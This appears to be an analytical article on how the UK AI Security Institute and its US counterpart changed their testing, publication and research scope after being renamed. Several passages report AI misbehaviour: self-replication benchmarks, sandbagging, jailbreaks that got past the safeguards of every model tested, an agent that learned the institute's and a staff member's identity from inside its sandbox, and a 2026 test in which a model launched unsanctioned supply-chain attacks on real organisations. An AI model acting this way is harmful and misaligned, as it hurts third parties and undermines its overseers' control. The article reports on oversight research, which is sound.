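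LAB-Bench has 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as reading a table in a paper or interpreting a DNA sequence. American staff chose it because the best models already matched experts on textbook knowledge, so a slightly higher score there would have shown little about risk. Biologists with PhDs had also answered the questions, for comparison. Without tools, Claude did much worse than the biologists on everything except reading tables, but with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

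The UK institute published nothing from its own biology tests of Claude, so it was already withholding some results three months before ministers put "security" in its name.

In the 2024 test of o1, US AISI gave the model ten attempts at each hacking puzzle. On an average attempt, o1 solved 35% of the puzzles, against 30% for the best comparison model. Its lead was larger when a puzzle counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. On UK AISI's tasks for a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 tied with the best comparison model at 46%. The two institutes also had experts from the NSA and CISA read the transcripts and comment on how realistic the puzzles were. The results of this test were public. Eighteen months later, Donald Trump put the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge of classified hacking tests.

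The 2024 scores are a poor basis for judging later ones. The US institute stopped each attempt at a puzzle after 100 messages, and in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast progress appears to be. A fair comparison of the institutes before and after their changes has to look at which subjects they studied, which models they could test and what they published.

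### What the UK institute kept, added and dropped

The institute's list of subjects was already changing before it was renamed. Its founding paper of November 2023 included bias, privacy and effects on democracy. techUK (2024) reported that by February 2024 the institute was testing for misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Its first published results, announced that May in AISI's *Fourth progress report*, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. In November 2024, before its name changed, the AI Security Institute again listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of its tests.

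Two documents show AISI's priorities after the rename. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, sets out what staff planned to study but omits details of the chemistry and biology work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results from two years of testing.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Trends Report, December 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
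| Hacking | Yes | Yes, with more than 80 automated tests | Yes | Kept |
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, as "dual-use science" | Yes | Kept |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Loss of control | Deception, self-replication, resisting intervention | Autonomous systems, control and alignment | Self-replication, hiding abilities during tests | Kept and enlarged |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Yes | Yes, as "human influence" | Yes | Kept |
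| Effects on democracy | Yes | Political manipulation | Voters' use of chatbots | Kept in part |
| Fraud and other crime | Mainly cybercrime | Yes, as "criminal misuse" | No section | Added |
| AI in markets, jobs and infrastructure | No | Yes, as "societal resilience" | Critical infrastructure only | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Privacy | Yes | Not as a subject of its own | No | Dropped |

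Kyle had told MPs in a letter that the institute would not focus on bias. He did not mention privacy, so that subject disappeared with less notice.

The AI Security Institute's work on societal resilience fits badly with the idea that the institute retreated to national security. The institute called the work "a new research activity for 2025". It covered overreliance on AI, unreliable answers that endanger health, and changes in the labour market. When the institute introduced the team in July 2025, five months after ministers had supposedly narrowed its job, it mentioned chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm, and schools struggling with tools that undermined learning. Critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted governments to pay attention to present harms of this kind, and the institute was now taking up some of them.

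The new work on crime began with a small test. Staff wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and sent them to a range of models. Another model sorted each answer into substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test measured whether models complied, not whether their advice would work, and used only single written questions. Staff planned to add images, audio and comparisons with people using ordinary internet search. AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work when it published a post on its approach to criminal misuse, so the team that Kyle launched in February 2025 took some time to fill.

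### Counting the institute's posts

An institute's stated priorities can differ from what its staff do. Counting the posts on AISI's blog before and after the institute was renamed on 14 February 2025 gives a rough check. The count below runs to 20 April 2026 and sorts posts by the institute's own labels. It excludes posts labelled "Organisation", which are mostly announcements.

| Label | Before the rename | Rest of 2025 | January to 20 April 2026 |
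|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Science of Evaluations | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cyber & Autonomous Systems | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Safety Cases | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Societal Resilience | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineering | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **23** | **11** |

The institute published six of the eight early posts in 2024, starting in August, and the other two in the weeks just before it was renamed. Its pace then rose from about 1.4 posts a month to 2.4, probably because it had hired many more researchers.

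Human influence and societal resilience together accounted for one of the eight posts before the rename (13%) and six of the 34 after it (18%). Two of those six are about crime, and without them the later share is 12%, almost the same as before. These figures don't support the claim that the institute abandoned social questions, but they can't rule out a modest decline, because the early sample is so small. One more post on the subject in 2024 would have raised the early share to 22%.

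The count omits important work, which is a bigger problem than its small size. None of the 42 posts has a chemistry or biology label, although the institute had tested models for those risks from the start. The count also excludes "Organisation" posts, and with them the two joint tests of 2024, the most substantial evaluations the institute had published by then. It gives a study with tens of thousands of participants the same weight as a note about software. The labels are those on the site in April 2026, and the institute may have changed them on older posts since publication.

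None of the titles from either period mentions bias or discrimination. The institute had published little, if anything, on the subject before ministers ruled it out.

### What the Trends Report made public

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies before December 2025. The Trends Report drew on tests of more than 30 models. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 the best completed about half. PhD-level experts scored 38% on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored about 60% higher.

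The institute also found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. An expert broke one model's safeguards in about ten minutes using a published method. Breaking those of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds, so the improvement does not apply to safeguards in general.

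The report names no model or company in these results, so a hospital choosing between two chatbots could learn that safeguards vary, but not which chatbot has the better ones. The joint reports of 2024 were more useful for this, though US AISI and UK AISI warned readers against using them to compare products.

But the AI Security Institute kept publishing results for named models. In November 2025 it described tests of how three Claude models behaved, including a version that Anthropic had not yet released at the time of testing. In spring 2026 it published its hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

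### Persuasion and emotional dependence

The institute's largest published study of people came out in *Science* in December 2025. It had more than 76,000 participants, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The researchers asked people for their views on political issues, had them talk to a chatbot, and then measured how much their views had changed compared with a control group's.

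Larger models persuaded people more. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than its size, so a small open model with the right training could rival a much larger one. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts that sounded checkable, and it also made the models less accurate.

A security agency could easily justify this study, because it shows how cheaply somebody might build a propaganda tool. The institute's other research on voters is harder to justify as security work. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and their belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount. AISI noted that other studies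 had found otherwise.

The work on emotional dependence has even less to do with hostile attacks. In a representative survey of 2,028 British people, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so every day. The researchers also followed an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. During one outage, hourly posts rose to more than 30 times their usual number, and many users described anxiety or trouble sleeping.

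Some of this work must have begun before February 2025, so these studies are weaker evidence than they seem that the institute kept a broad scope after that date. The voter survey covered an election held in July 2024, when the institute still had its old name. Research can take a year or more to appear, so publications from 2025 partly reflect decisions from 2024. The posts from 2026 are better evidence. In April the AI Security Institute published work on chatbots that flatter their users, and in June it published a test in five languages of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

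### Alignment and loss of control

The institute's research on loss of control grew after the rename, which suggests that it had not narrowed its work to human enemies. In April 2025, two months after the rename, it published RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI system would have to manage to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a group of 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks are simplified, and models were still bad at the later stages, such as keeping a copy running unnoticed.

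The institute also looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do by deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do this when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts from the institute's own tests found no model that reasoned about sandbagging unprompted, although a few noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The search covered only what the models wrote, so it would have missed any sandbagging that their written reasoning didn't reveal.

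In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, and the institute had announced the first 60 funded projects on its blog, an average of at most £450,000 per project. The fund is large relative to the institute's £66 million budget for 2025–26, although other organizations supplied part of the fund.

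The institute's own alignment team had an aim that was even more unusual for a security body. It wanted to use mathematics as well as experiments to find ways of guaranteeing that AI systems stay honest as they become more capable than people. On this subject, the record contradicts the narrowing that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes.

Ministers had kept loss of control in scope, which allowed the work. Soon after the rename, the UK government launched a research fund with human oversight as a priority, and Hogarth called alignment and oversight two of the field's main open questions.

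### Open-weight models and hacking

Kyle had also told the institute to test models from any country, "open or closed". In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and block attackers, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public. If a closed model becomes able to break into a common type of server in January, the servers' owners may have until May to fix the weakness before an open-weight model can do the same, whereas in 2025 they might have had until July.

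In May, the US center had estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, a gap several months larger than the British estimate. The US estimate covered five subjects, while the British one covered only hacking. That can't fully explain the difference, because hacking was one of DeepSeek's weakest subjects in the American tests, so testing only hacking should have made the British gap larger. The choice of tasks, the computing power allowed for each attempt and the closed models used for comparison could also have contributed.

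The British institute and the US center were still working together on 23 July 2026, when the British institute's blog published their joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. Six weeks earlier, officials in Washington had reportedly told the center to stop publishing its findings on models, but at least one piece of its work still became public through the British blog.

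### The test that went wrong

The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine hacking test in July 2026, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later identified the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the action as an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model had internet access during the test and that its safeguards against hacking were switched off.

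Testers normally switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and the institute had asked companies for this since 2024. Doing so with a live internet connection is much harder to defend. The institute also had reasons to be careful. In March it had released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run them. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of its research. The word "sustained" also suggests that nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents immediately.

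The institute handled the aftermath better. It published an account of the incident, investigated why the model had behaved as it did, and on 1 October described the security changes it had made and those it still planned. It also based a test on the accident. In these simulations, run that September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

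But the institute was investigating itself. MPs have since called for compulsory incident reports from AI companies, and the same rule should cover government testers, who run the most capable models with the fewest protections. The accident also fits the institute's new name poorly, because no enemy was involved. The danger came from a model that went beyond its instructions, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a "safety" problem.

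### Inspect, the software that outlived the names

The UK institute released Inspect, its free testing software, in spring 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the tools a model may use and a way of marking the answers. Inspect then runs the model through the tasks, which can include long exchanges, and can use a second model to mark the answers. Because the code is public, another laboratory can repeat a test without writing its own version.

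Differences in software can make test results hard to compare. In the Network's first joint exercise, they led members to get different scores on the same mathematics test. When the US institute tested o1 a month later, its staff adapted the public hacking puzzles to run on agents built with Inspect.

The institute kept adding to the software after February 2025. In June it released tools for building hacking tests, in August tools for safer sandboxes, and in October tools for experiments on controlling AI agents. In 2026 it added programs for reading transcripts and for deciding when a test has run long enough to give a reliable score. Beaumont described the collection as the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools.

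Inspect survived the changes of government largely because it needed few people's consent. No company has to grant access to it, and no minister can recall the copies others have downloaded. It also has no political content, since the same program can test for bias or for bomb-making advice. Inspect is therefore a good example of continuity in technical methods, but weak evidence about the institute's priorities.

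### The three readings of a rename

Renaming an institute may change nothing else, come with a narrower mandate, or protect its work from politicians who dislike the old name. The evidence suggests that the renames worked differently in the two countries.

| Feature | UK institute after February 2025 | US center after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lost bias and privacy; gained crime and societal resilience; enlarged work on loss of control | Kept severe misuse; lost most social harms; gained comparisons with Chinese models |
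| Access | Continued, with an interruption in September 2026 | Agreements with developers continued; depth of testing unknown |
| Publication | More results, including some on named American models | Reports on Chinese models, then a halt |

In Britain, the view that little but the institute's name changed is mostly right about the testing. At the end of 2025 the institute was still studying its main subjects from 2024 and examining models before release. Those who say its scope narrowed are right about bias and privacy, but it added at least as much as it dropped. Beaumont wrote of a "clearer, more focused remit", though the institute had just taken on embezzlement, emotional dependence and the labour market as subjects.

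There is little sign that renaming the British institute protected anything. Labour had promised to support and expand the institute a month before the change, so its survival was not in doubt. Ministers may have hoped that the new name would preserve access to American models under Trump, but it helped only temporarily, if at all. In September 2026 the institute lost early access to some of those models because of their origin and capabilities, not because of its name.

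In the United States, the changes were more than cosmetic, because they affected what the center published. The joint reports of 2024 covered how two American models performed in hacking, biology and software. After June 2025, the only individual models whose evaluations the center published were Chinese, and a year later it stopped publishing those too, apart from the joint assessment in London. The center's scope also moved towards competition with China, so "redirected" describes the change better than "narrowed".

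The view that renaming protected an institute has more support in America, where some Republicans liked the testing but not the term "AI safety". However, the center's testers had already survived one round of dismissals under the old name. If the new name helped, it protected the organization more than its work, since by the end of 2026 the center had lost its director, its public voice and the leading role in testing American models for hacking.

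### Capabilities or politics

The institutes might have changed course even with the same governments in charge, because the models changed so much. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. After *t* months, a starting length *L*₀ becomes:

$$L(t) = L_0 \times 2^{t/8}$$

At this rate, the length of task a model can manage grows eightfold in two years, for example from ten minutes to 80. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had found that the doubling time was getting shorter. These figures would have justified more testing of models' hacking abilities regardless of who was prime minister.

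Kyle made this argument himself when he wrote to MPs of a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. The explanation also fits the growth in work on self-replication and sandbagging, which would have been pointless with models too weak to attempt either, and the persuasion research, since larger models turned out to be more persuasive. Unlike politics, it also explains why a Labour government in London and a Republican one in Washington both put hacking near the top of their lists.

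The administration's priorities explain the changes that better models can't. Bias and privacy disappeared from the testing, though they were no less important as models improved and millions more people used them. No technical result required the US center to count Chinese Communist Party talking points or to publish results only for Chinese models.

In its 2025 agenda, the UK institute (AISI) wrote that it had adjusted its research as AI's abilities and dangers changed, and also to reflect the priorities of the government and other countries. The technical changes alone would probably have led it to add most of the new work. Criminal misuse is the main exception, because the fraud and abuse images that ministers wanted studied did not depend on the most capable models.
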